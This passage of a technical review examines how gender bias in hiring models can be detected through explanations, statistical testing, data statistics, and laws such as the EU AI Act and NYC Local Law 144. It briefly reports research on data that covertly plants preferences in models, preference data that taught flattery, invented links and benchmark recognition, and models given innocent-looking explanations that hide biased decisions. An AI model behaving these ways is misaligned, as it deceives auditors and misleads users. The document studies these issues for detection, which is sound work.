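| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw concept activation scores rejected the defective model. Uninformed participants who saw heat maps or concept activation scores rated it one point below the sound model, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer with the same opinion might well approve the model.

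Knowing the shortcut mattered because an explanation of one prediction can cover only what is in that input. A heat map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. A developer who studied explanations for a hundred men's résumés would never see the penalty that Amazon's tool gave to the word "women's". If the explanations gave a high score to "captured", the developer would still have to know that men use the word more often to recognize the bias. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems in their hate-speech tests by starting with a list of group words and comments that contained them. Writing style in a résumé might be comparable to the blurred background, because it is spread over the whole text and may give no single word a high score. That comparison is a guess, since Adebayo and colleagues used only images. They cite a similar test on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which how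 well attribution worked depended on the task and the shortcut.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected the same year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity scores can't be used to distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. In a simple simulated test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000.

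Their alternative replaces the human judge with a classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 defective image models and 100 sound ones. They then trained the classifier to tell which kind of model had produced an explanation, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

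With a small square as the shortcut, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time from heat maps and 89 per cent from influential training examples. On images without the square, it was right 84 per cent of the time from heat maps and 94 per cent from training examples in the class linked to the square, and 59 and 86 per cent in the other classes. So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when the shortcut is absent from the image, though Cardozo and colleagues found that people often cannot see that evidence.

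The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues showed that people did not find unknown shortcuts, and Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations contained some trace of them. But each of their classifiers learned from 140 labeled models, half of which had the same planted fault. To assemble such a collection, a developer would already have to know what to look for.

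Later work has mostly repeated this pattern. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings used to train an emotion classifier. Explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper presents this as a way to expose faults unknown to the developer, but the researchers ran the explanations on recordings that contained the coughs, and in the example shown, a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) compares the search for an unknown fault to looking for a needle in a haystack. Automatic methods can pick out unusual behaviour, but experts have to check it because some of it may be medically sound but rare.

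Newer tools try to suggest which biases to suspect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for possible shortcuts in the internal directions of image models, without labels that mark the bias. *SPELUNKA* (2026) examines which features an image-and-text model links to a query such as "person". On one collection of faces, it found 20 features that were over- or under-represented by more than 5 per cent in at least one model. Of the 15 associations that the researchers could check on a second collection, 14 had the same direction. Similarly, for hiring decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest attributes and then tested each one.

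These tools turn an open-ended search into a list of candidates, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such shortcuts as a significant challenge. It notes that sparse autoencoders show promise with simple shortcuts but often fail on data unlike the training data. Someone also has to test each candidate on a set of cases.

### How many cases are enough

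Suppose a developer compares selection rates for women and men. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. When both rates are near one half, the square bracket is about 0.5, and the top of the fraction comes to about 3.92. A gap of 10 points then needs 3.92 / 0.1², or about 390 people per group. A gap of 2 points needs 3.92 / 0.02², or about 9,800. Dividing the gap by five multiplies the number of cases by 25.

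For a true positive rate gap, only qualified people count. The last column assumes that one applicant in five is qualified.

| Gap to detect | Cases per group | Applicants per group, if only the qualified count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 49,000 |

In the invented example of an employer with 200 applicants, the model recognised 30 of 40 qualified women and 54 of 60 qualified men, a gap of 15 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 30 points, so a test this small can barely distinguish a fair model from a very unfair one. Testing a classifier that sorts biographies into 28 occupations is harder still, because the test needs enough women and men in every occupation.

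Low selection rates make ratios harder to check. If a model selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.8, which is the limit under the four-fifths rule. A test needs about 390 people per group to detect that difference. If the model selects 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, the ratio is the same, but the test needs about 3,200 people per group.

Testing many attributes also requires more cases. A developer who tests 20 independent attributes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model uses none of them. Arcuschin and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level falls to 0.25 per cent, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 750 people per group instead of 390.

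Swap tests need far fewer cases than comparisons between separate groups of women and men. They compare each text with an altered copy of itself, so differences between applicants don't affect the result. In the earlier example, changing the name reversed 6 per cent of decisions and gave women a net advantage of 3 percentage points. A swap test could detect an effect like this with about 520 résumés. Detecting a 3-point gap between separate groups of real applicants would take about 4,400 women and 4,400 men.

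### Whether explanations can settle a claim of fairness

A developer can also build a model that makes biased decisions but produces innocent-looking explanations. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* questions whether output-based explanations can certify a model. More broadly, it claims that without causal assumptions, observational data is not enough to determine whether a model's explanations are fair.

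The survey illustrates the concern with two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but the explanations show that it penalised one more heavily for debt and rewarded the other more generously for income. A comparison of approval rates would find nothing wrong. Explanations are fair, under the survey's definition, if

P(*E* | *X*rel = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *X*rel = *x*, *A* = *b*)

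for all groups *a* and *b* and all values *x*. Here *E* is the explanation, *A* is the person's group, and *X*rel stands for the features relevant to the task, leaving out the group and its proxies. In words, people with the same relevant features should receive the same range of explanations, whatever their group.

The survey argues that any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair model. This does not show that honest developers often produce such pairs by accident.

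As with other causal questions, nobody can observe the alternative case, which here is the explanation Anna Keller would have received as a man. An auditor can invent a male counterpart, match Keller with a similar man, or use a causal model, but each option requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

This seems right about people, but the definition leaves its most important assumption implicit in the choice of *X*rel. Suppose that, among applicants with seven years of experience to the employer whose formula rewards experience and an unbroken career, 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women have unbroken careers. If career breaks are relevant to the job, the auditor should compare women and men with the same experience and the same history of breaks. The formula treats them identically, so the explanations are fair. If breaks are a proxy for gender, the auditor should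 compare everyone with seven years of experience. The explanations are then unfair, because they show 10 points for an unbroken career for 90 per cent of the men but only 60 per cent of the women.

The model and the data are the same in both cases. Collecting more applications would give more precise measurements of the 90 and the 60, but it would not settle whether a break makes someone worse at the job or whether an employer may count it. A simpler model would not settle these questions either. The survey rates scorecards and other directly readable models as able to meet four of its five requirements by design. The employer's formula is already a scorecard, and people who read it could still disagree about career breaks.

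The causal objection mostly doesn't apply to swap tests, because they change a text rather than a person. However, they can't rule out bias on inputs that nobody tested.

### What appears only in use

An unchanged model can produce different results when different people apply. Suppose a model shortlists 50 per cent of applicants with unbroken careers and 20 per cent of those with breaks, regardless of gender. In the test data, 10 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have had a break, so the model shortlists 47 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women. After launch, the employer advertises to parents returning to work, and half of the women who apply have had a break. The model now shortlists 35 per cent of women, and the gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 12. A developer who knew that the model penalised breaks could have calculated this in advance for any assumed mix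 of applicants, but the actual mix becomes known only in use.

Staff who act on a model's recommendations can add bias or remove it. If a model recommends 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and recruiters interview all the recommended men but turn down ten of the recommended women, no test of the model could reveal the resulting gap. Recruiters might also notice that the model undervalues people with career breaks and overrule it. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) study a hospital tool that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, while coordinators always make the final decision about whom to move. Testing the predictions alone would not reveal whether coordinators trust them more for some patients than for others.

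Decisions made with a model's advice can also become later training data. If recruiters follow the advice 95 per cent of the time and the developer uses their decisions as the next set of labels, the old model will appear to be 95 per cent accurate, however poor its advice. Using job performance as the label avoids this circularity, but employers observe the performance only of people they hired. A firm that never hires anyone with a career break will collect no evidence that such people do well. Researchers have simulated a feedback loop with the biographies in Bias in Bios.

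Finding these effects requires monitoring the system after launch, using gender labels and records of what the model recommended and what staff decided. A limited trial can provide early evidence, but it already uses the system on real applicants, who may lose an interview.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some early testing compulsory. It classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. For these systems, the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the setting where people will use the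 system. Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure, sample size or explanation tool.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies these duties to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

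The amendment also replaced Article 10(5), which had allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. It already applies, so developers can prepare before the main duties begin. Organisations may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if they cannot find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

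Article 4a is of limited help with gender because European data protection law puts gender under the ordinary rules, not among the special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The new permission matters most for finding bias against, for example, women of a particular ethnic group. The deletion rule could make it hard for a developer to repeat a test on the same people later to check whether a correction has lasted.

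Under the amended Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can expect technical access from the original developer, including for testing. The developer doesn't have to provide this access if it has clearly specified that nobody may convert the system to high-risk use.

Hummel and colleagues explain that organisations that use high-risk systems will have their own duties after launch. These organisations must keep logs, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. If they identify a risk, they must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Hummel and colleagues also stress that explanation tools alone are not enough to meet the Act's obligations.

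New York City's Local Law 144 already covers automated hiring tools. The Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

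Under DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor must also calculate *impact ratios*, which compare each group's rate with the highest. The audit must normally use data from the tool's actual use. An employer adopting a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' data, and auditors may use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for test data. Auditors must not infer people's sex or race, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

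The 2 per cent rule could exclude a group of 19 from an audit of 1,000 people. A selection rate for so small a group would mean little, but excluding it would leave any bias against it unreported. The required ratios also don't account for qualifications. The invented employer's model has a ratio of 0.6 for women, but even a perfect model would reach only 0.67, because fewer of the women are qualified. The audit doesn't have to examine proxies or explanations.

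Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool that gets a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing problems with how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may change, since the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively, according to its November note *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

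## What can be detected before training

Before training, there is no model to explain. A developer can instead compute statistics on the data, explain a stand-in model that takes little compute to train, or pass the data through an existing trained model.

### Counts and label rates

The simplest statistics are the number of people in each group and the share of each group with a favourable label. Suppose an employer has 1,000 past applications for two kinds of post.

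| Post | Men | Men hired | Women | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 | 240 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Office | 100 | 10 (10%) | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| Both | 700 | 250 (36%) | 300 | 45 (15%) |

The employer hired 36 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women, but hired both at the same rate within each kind of post. Gender therefore doesn't help a model predict hiring if the post is one of its inputs. If the post is left out, the model could use gender as a proxy for it, and would then underrate women who apply to the warehouse. The same gap in labels can be harmless or harmful, depending on the model's inputs.

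A hiring dataset can be biased even if men and women were hired at the same rate. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, assessors who hired the same share of each underrated the women, and this bias can't be detected from the labels alone.

### Scoring a word's association with gender

A developer can also count which words tend to occur near "he" and "she" in text. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, measured gender bias both in a body of text and in the output of a model trained on it. They gave the example that "doctor" occurs more often with male pronouns.

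Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, use a score based on *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *g*) = log [ P(*w*, *g*) / (P(*w*) × P(*g*)) ]

P(*w*, *g*) is the probability that a short stretch of text, ten words long in the study, contains both *w* and *g*. The association score is PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he"), so a positive score means that *w* is more strongly associated with "she" than with "he".

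Take "captured", one of the verbs that Amazon's recruiting tool favoured, and suppose that a collection of résumés and references contains 100,000 stretches of ten words. "He" occurs in 20,000 of them, "she" in 10,000 and "captured" in 500. Of those 500, 150 also contain "he" and 30 contain "she". With natural logarithms,

PMI("captured", "he") = log [0.0015 / (0.005 × 0.2)] = log 1.5 = 0.41

PMI("captured", "she") = log [0.0003 / (0.005 × 0.1)] = log 0.6 = −0.51

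The score is −0.51 − 0.41, or −0.92. The overall frequency of "captured" cancels out, so the score compares only how common the word is near "she" and near "he". Raising *e* to the power −0.92 gives 0.4, so "captured" is 40 per cent as common near "she" as near "he". The raw counts of 30 and 150 give only 20 per cent because they aren't adjusted for "he" being twice as common as "she" in this collection.

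Someone still has to read the resulting list. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, used a similar score on Wikipedia biographies, dividing a word's frequency in texts about one gender by its overall frequency. The words most associated with men included "presiding" and "oversee", and those most associated with women included "modelling" and "cooking". But the women's list also included "steamed", "towed" and "aground", probably because some of the pages were about ships, which writers often call "she".

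Scores for single words also miss meanings that depend on context. Dinan and colleagues point out that "bag" refers to a woman only after "old", and that "cup" suggests a man only with "wear".

A model can also favour one gender in sentences that contain no words strongly associated with either. Belem and colleagues computed their score on the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models, and picked 500 words from those with scores close to zero, which include "time", "good" and "work". They had ChatGPT write sentences around the words, kept only sentences in which every word had a weak gender association, and made a "he" and a "she" version of each. They then tested 28 language models on these sentences and on filtered versions of two older tests. They counted a model as fair on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.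 By this standard, the models were fair on only 9 to 41 per cent of the pairs. Of the 28 models, 22 gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than "We appreciate that she's here".

The score itself may explain part of this result. It is designed to cancel out how common "he" and "she" are overall, but a model also learns those frequencies. In the invented collection above, a model that reproduced the data perfectly would give "he" twice the probability of "she" beside a word with a score of zero, and would fail the test. Both the group counts and the association scores are therefore needed, since either can look harmless when the other does not.

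### How well counts predict a model's bias

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a trained model's gender bias such counts could have predicted. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The researchers used software to find the people in the images and label their apparent gender. Of the almost 200 million labels, 42 per cent were for men and 35 per cent for women.

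For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", the researchers calculated what share of the images with that word in their captions showed women, leaving out images that showed both women and men. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images to text, linked each word to pictures of women or of men. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures they used to test it. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar data, the figure was about 64 per cent. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images showed people who were not white.

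The statistic explains about two-thirds of the variation, which is a lot for a measure that needs no model. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from indirect links. If "sailor" often occurs near "captain" and "captain" mostly occurs with men, a model may link "sailor" to men more strongly than the direct count implies. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

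A good fit also doesn't measure the size of the bias. Suppose women make up 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the training images for three words, and 20, 50 and 80 per cent of a model's output for those words. A straight line fits these points perfectly, although the model has tripled every imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues could fit their line because the models already existed. Before training, a developer would have to assume that the new model will exaggerate imbalances to the same degree as earlier ones.

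That assumption is risky. According to Biderman and colleagues, a 2022 study by Hall and colleagues found that classifiers exaggerate bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the category they are supposed to learn. The study also found that the amount of exaggeration varies with the model's capacity. In biographies, gender is probably easier to recognise than occupation, since "she" is much easier to spot than the evidence that someone is a surgeon.

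A count may also become less useful as training goes on. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) followed one English language model through training and found that word frequency gradually stopped predicting the model's gender bias. Meanwhile, the correlation between that bias and the real proportions of men and women in each occupation rose to about 40 per cent.

### Predicting gender from supposedly neutral text

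A developer can delete the explicit gender indicators and train a probe on the remaining text to catch combinations of words that single-word scores miss.

Dinan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia text. They trained classifiers, each on a different version of the text, to decide whether a text was about a man, a woman or neither. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that the classifiers labelled correctly.

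| Text | About men | About women | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Without gendered words | 86.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Without gendered words or names | 82.1 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 |

Even without gendered words or names, the classifier recognised 82 per cent of the texts about men and about women. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because it also labelled many more of the neutral texts as being about a man or a woman. But its average of 73 per cent is still far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three choices. Researchers have also found that gender can be predicted from occupational biographies after gendered words are removed.

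When a small classifier used as a probe can predict gender from the text, any later model that reads the text at least as well could also use that gender information. A developer learns much less when the probe fails, because a larger model may find patterns that the small classifier cannot represent.

Neither result shows that the real model will rely on gender information, because a word must also help predict the label. Suppose a probe on an employer's past applications gives a lot of weight to "netball" and "captured". If applicants who mentioned netball were hired as often as similar applicants who didn't, the word would add little to a model's predictions of hiring decisions. But "captured" is worth investigating if assessors favoured people who wrote it. A developer can check for this by training a second small classifier to predict the hiring decisions and looking for words that both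 classifiers weight heavily.

### When a stand-in's explanation carries over

The second classifier stands in for the real model, and the developer can examine it with feature attribution, swap tests or any of the other tools. A stand-in is needed only when the real model takes too much time or computing power to train more than once. A developer can train a small résumé classifier in an hour and test it directly before anyone uses it.

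In a linear model, the gap between men's and women's average scores is the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times the difference between its means for men and women. The differences in means come from the data, so they are the same for every model, but the weights are specific to the stand-in model and may not carry over to the system trained later.

The invented employer's score of 3 × years of experience + 10 × unbroken career produced a gap of 6 points, half of it from career breaks. If this score was the stand-in and the real model learned 1 × years of experience + 15 × unbroken career, the gap for the same applicants would be 1 × 1 + 15 × 0.3, or 5.5 points. The total would hardly change, but career breaks would account for 4.5 of those points, or 82 per cent instead of half. Both models might predict past decisions about equally well, because people with unbroken careers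 also tend to have more experience.

Large AI companies routinely use small models to choose training data for big ones, so there is some evidence on how far such findings transfer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 versions of training data for language models in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. They ranked the versions by how well a model with 125 million parameters performed, then by how well a model with a billion parameters performed when its settings were tuned separately for each version. When the small model used ordinary settings, the two rankings differed greatly. Slightly increasing the small model's *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step changes the model, reversed the order of two versions of one dataset.

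They explain this by looking at a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the change in the model's error on test data is approximately

change = −η*a* + (η²/2)*c*

where *a* measures how closely the direction of the step matches what the test data require, and *c* measures how much the curvature of the error undoes the benefit. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 10 and *c* = 400, while dataset B has *a* = 8 and *c* = 100. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error falls by about 0.0098 with A and 0.0080 with B, so A looks better. With a rate of 0.02, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B, so B looks better.

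The second term almost vanishes at very low learning rates. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained the small model at a thirtieth of the usual learning rate or less, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95.

This makes stand-ins look promising for choosing between datasets, but Wang, Wu and colleagues measured prediction error and benchmark scores, not bias. Ranking datasets is also easier than explaining a model, because a ranking only has to get the order right. An explanation carries over only if both models use the same words for the same purpose, which may not hold when the stand-in is trained at a tiny learning rate.

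Biderman and colleagues also warn that even broad findings about a model can depend on the random numbers used to start its training, and that a behaviour in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data. They cite earlier work on predicting which texts a large language model will memorise, in which a partly trained copy of that model was a better predictor than a fully trained small one. If the same were true of gender bias, the best stand-in would be an early version of the real model, which would exist only after training had begun.

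A finding that the stand-in model relies on certain words is most credible when the stand-in starts from the same pretrained model as the real one, receives the same inputs and labels, and still relies on those words after the developer changes its size, learning rate and random starting point. If the word "captured" matters in only one run out of five, the model's reliance on it is a suspicion to test later.

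### Listing what preference data will teach

Before training a pretrained model further, a company can pass the new data through it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) does this with *preference data*, where each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on these examples makes a model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones, including in ways nobody intended. The method lists the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones before training starts.

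One method runs both answers in each preference pair through the existing model and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each answer. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so software groups features that tend to occur together. One group might cover refusals. The software also sorts the pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was preferred.

Each pair then gets a score for each group of features. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the group. Finally, the method compares the average score within a topic with the average everywhere else:

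Δ = (average score within the topic) − (average score outside it)

The comparison with other topics matters because preferred answers may be longer, which would make many features more active in them throughout the data.

A *two-sample test* then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the score for refusals averages −0.20 over 500 pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 over the other 9,500 pairs, so Δ is −0.25. If scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/9,500), or about 0.023. The difference is almost 11 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This dataset would teach a model to refuse dangerous requests less often. The researchers also keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model describes the remaining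 differences, and a person reads the examples.

A second version of the method groups the data by prompt topic. For example, it can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones.

Bhalla and colleagues applied both versions to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it to test the predictions. The topic-based version accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much each group of features changed, and the prompt-based version for 58 per cent. The prompts in this comparison came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for requests unlike those in the data.

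The method also uncovered faults that few people would have thought to look for. Some pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on standard safety tests. Others taught the model to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics, to write questionable fan fiction, to add mostly invented links on sensitive topics, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from. This partly removes the need to suspect a fault in advance, because the list comes from the data and a person only has to recognise which items are undesirable.

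None of the experiments in the main text tests for gender bias or any other demographic bias. One group of features covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, but the presence of that topic doesn't show how a model treats Jews or Christians. Hiring data would also be harder to analyse this way. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, which removes many irrelevant differences, but accepted and rejected résumés come from different people. Skills and experience would therefore probably rank highest, with "women's chess club" far below.

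### Filtering out an unwanted concept

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning the concepts they had found. In a controlled test, they altered 5 per cent of the training examples to teach a model an unwanted trait, such as formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They then compared several remedies. *Token filtering* excludes from training the words or parts of words that express the trait. *Reward shaping* keeps the text but subtracts a penalty from the training reward based on how strongly an answer expresses the trait.

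Token filtering worked less well than the other methods on diffuse traits such as formality, which run through a whole answer. It was among the best methods for reducing bold type, emojis and tables, which occupy a few identifiable tokens. Gender information in a résumé can be in single words, such as "she", or spread through the text, as with a writing style that is more common among men. Bhalla and colleagues did not test filtering on gender, but their experiments suggest that it would work much better on the words than on the style.

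Removing examples from one dataset may also fail because the model has learned the same thing from other data. After the researchers filtered out the questionable fan fiction, training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage.

### Simulating the effect of training

In *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues try to predict, without training a model, how a dataset would change its behaviour. They study datasets that look harmless but alter a model's preferences. To make one, researchers told a language model that it loved pandas, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that seemed related to pandas. Another model trained on the numbers still became fonder of pandas. A keyword search of such datasets found nothing suspicious, and neither did GPT-4o, even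 after the researchers told it hidden signals could be present.

Their method begins by running each training example through a model that has not yet been trained on the data. They record the activations at the last token of each example and average them in each layer:

*h* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*

Next, they ask the same model a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" While it processes the question, they add the average to its activations *a*, multiplied by a scaling factor α:

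*a*′ = *a* + α*h*

The prediction is the share of answers that mention pandas. The table compares predictions for Qwen3-14B with the results after the researchers trained it. All figures are percentages of answers that named the target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
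| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but missed most of a very large change. It predicted that New York's rate would rise and that New York would appear in most answers, but the rate fell and it appeared in almost none. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference reduced the rate even further, to 0.8 per cent, so the drop seems to have come from training on this kind of material in general. The biased data did produce a slightly higher rate than the ordinary data.

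The choice of scaling factor makes even the successes hard to assess. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one place they describe the chosen factor as the largest at which the model still wrote coherently and showed the preference most strongly. If they chose it that way, the method could hardly have predicted a fall, because a factor of 0 leaves the original rate unchanged and they were looking for higher rates. The results were also sensitive to the factor. In one set of tests for Reagan, the predicted rate was 15.6 per cent with a factor of 1 and 17.6 per cent with a factor of 2, but zero with a factor of 3, which broke the model's output. Before training, a developer has no actual rate to compare these predictions with.

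Every example in the biased datasets came from the biased source, whereas real training data would mix such examples with ordinary ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mixing would make prediction harder. Prediction also saved little time in absolute terms. For pandas, it took about seven and a half minutes and the training it replaced took 42, so a developer working at this scale could train the model and test it instead.

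The experiments on bias tested preferences for an animal, a politician and two places, but not gender. Hiring bias has a different structure, which a single average may be unable to represent. Suppose assessors accepted 100 men and rejected 100 women in one dataset, and did the reverse in another. If a model's activations simply added a part for gender to a part for the decision, both datasets would have the same average, because each is half men, half women, half acceptances and half rejections. Yet training on them would give a model opposite biases. Real activations are not so simple and might preserve some trace of which decision went with which gender, but nobody has shown that the method could find it.

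### Tracing a concept back to training examples

*Data attribution* works in the opposite direction, from a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible for it. Older methods start from one particular output and often pick out examples that merely share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start instead from a concept direction in the model's activations. The influence of a training example *z* on a concept *v* is

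influence = (∇*f*ᵥ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) shows how the model's error on the example changes as its weights change, and so which way training on the example moves the weights. ∇*f*ᵥ shows which changes to the weights would strengthen the concept, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the error. An example has a large influence when training on it moves the weights in the direction that strengthens the concept.

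The method needs a trained model because it calculates all three quantities at the trained weights, and because the behaviour it traces does not exist before training. A developer could apply it to a trial model, remove the most influential examples and train again. Kowal and colleagues did this with datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. It reduced the "evil" and sycophantic behaviour that the data had caused, but they did not test it on gender bias.

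They also derive a much faster approximation, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. Since the approximation needs only a model that already represents the concept, a developer could run it on a pretrained model before training that model further. But with a gender direction, it would rank résumés by how strongly they indicate gender, and a résumé can strongly indicate gender without teaching a model to favour anyone.

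## The argument for deleting gendered words, premise by premise

The simplest way to keep a model from using gender is to delete the words that state it. *Scrubbing* means deleting these explicit gender indicators from text before training a model on it or applying a model to it. The argument for scrubbing has three premises:

1. Explicit gender indicators carry the gender information in a text.
2. A model that receives no gender information cannot rely on gender.
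3. A model that does not rely on gender treats women and men equally.

If all three premises were true, a developer could prevent gender bias by deleting a short list of words from the data before training, without needing to know anyone's gender.

The idea behind the argument is called *fairness through unawareness*. Under this standard, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains, a system is fair if its data leave out demographic attributes and its predictions make no explicit use of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel call much the same requirement *anti-classification* and write it as

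*d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) for all *x* and *x*′ with the same unprotected features

where *d* is the decision. Scrubbing meets this requirement automatically for the words it deletes. Once "she" and "he" are gone, the two versions of a biography in a swap test are the same text, so the model must treat them alike. A swap test of those words therefore can't show whether any bias remains.

Critics of unawareness usually point to proxies, which are other features that encode the same attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the approach ineffective for this reason. The objection is correct in principle, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much gender information remains in real text after scrubbing, or how much harm that information does.

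### When scrubbing would be enough

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, set out a condition under which scrubbing would work. Let *X* be a scrubbed biography, *G* the person's gender and *Y* their true occupation. The condition is

P(*X* = *x* | *G* = woman, *Y* = *y*) = P(*X* = *x* | *G* = man, *Y* = *y*)

for every text *x* and every occupation *y*. In words, female surgeons and male surgeons write the same kinds of biography once the gendered words are gone, and so do women and men in every other occupation.

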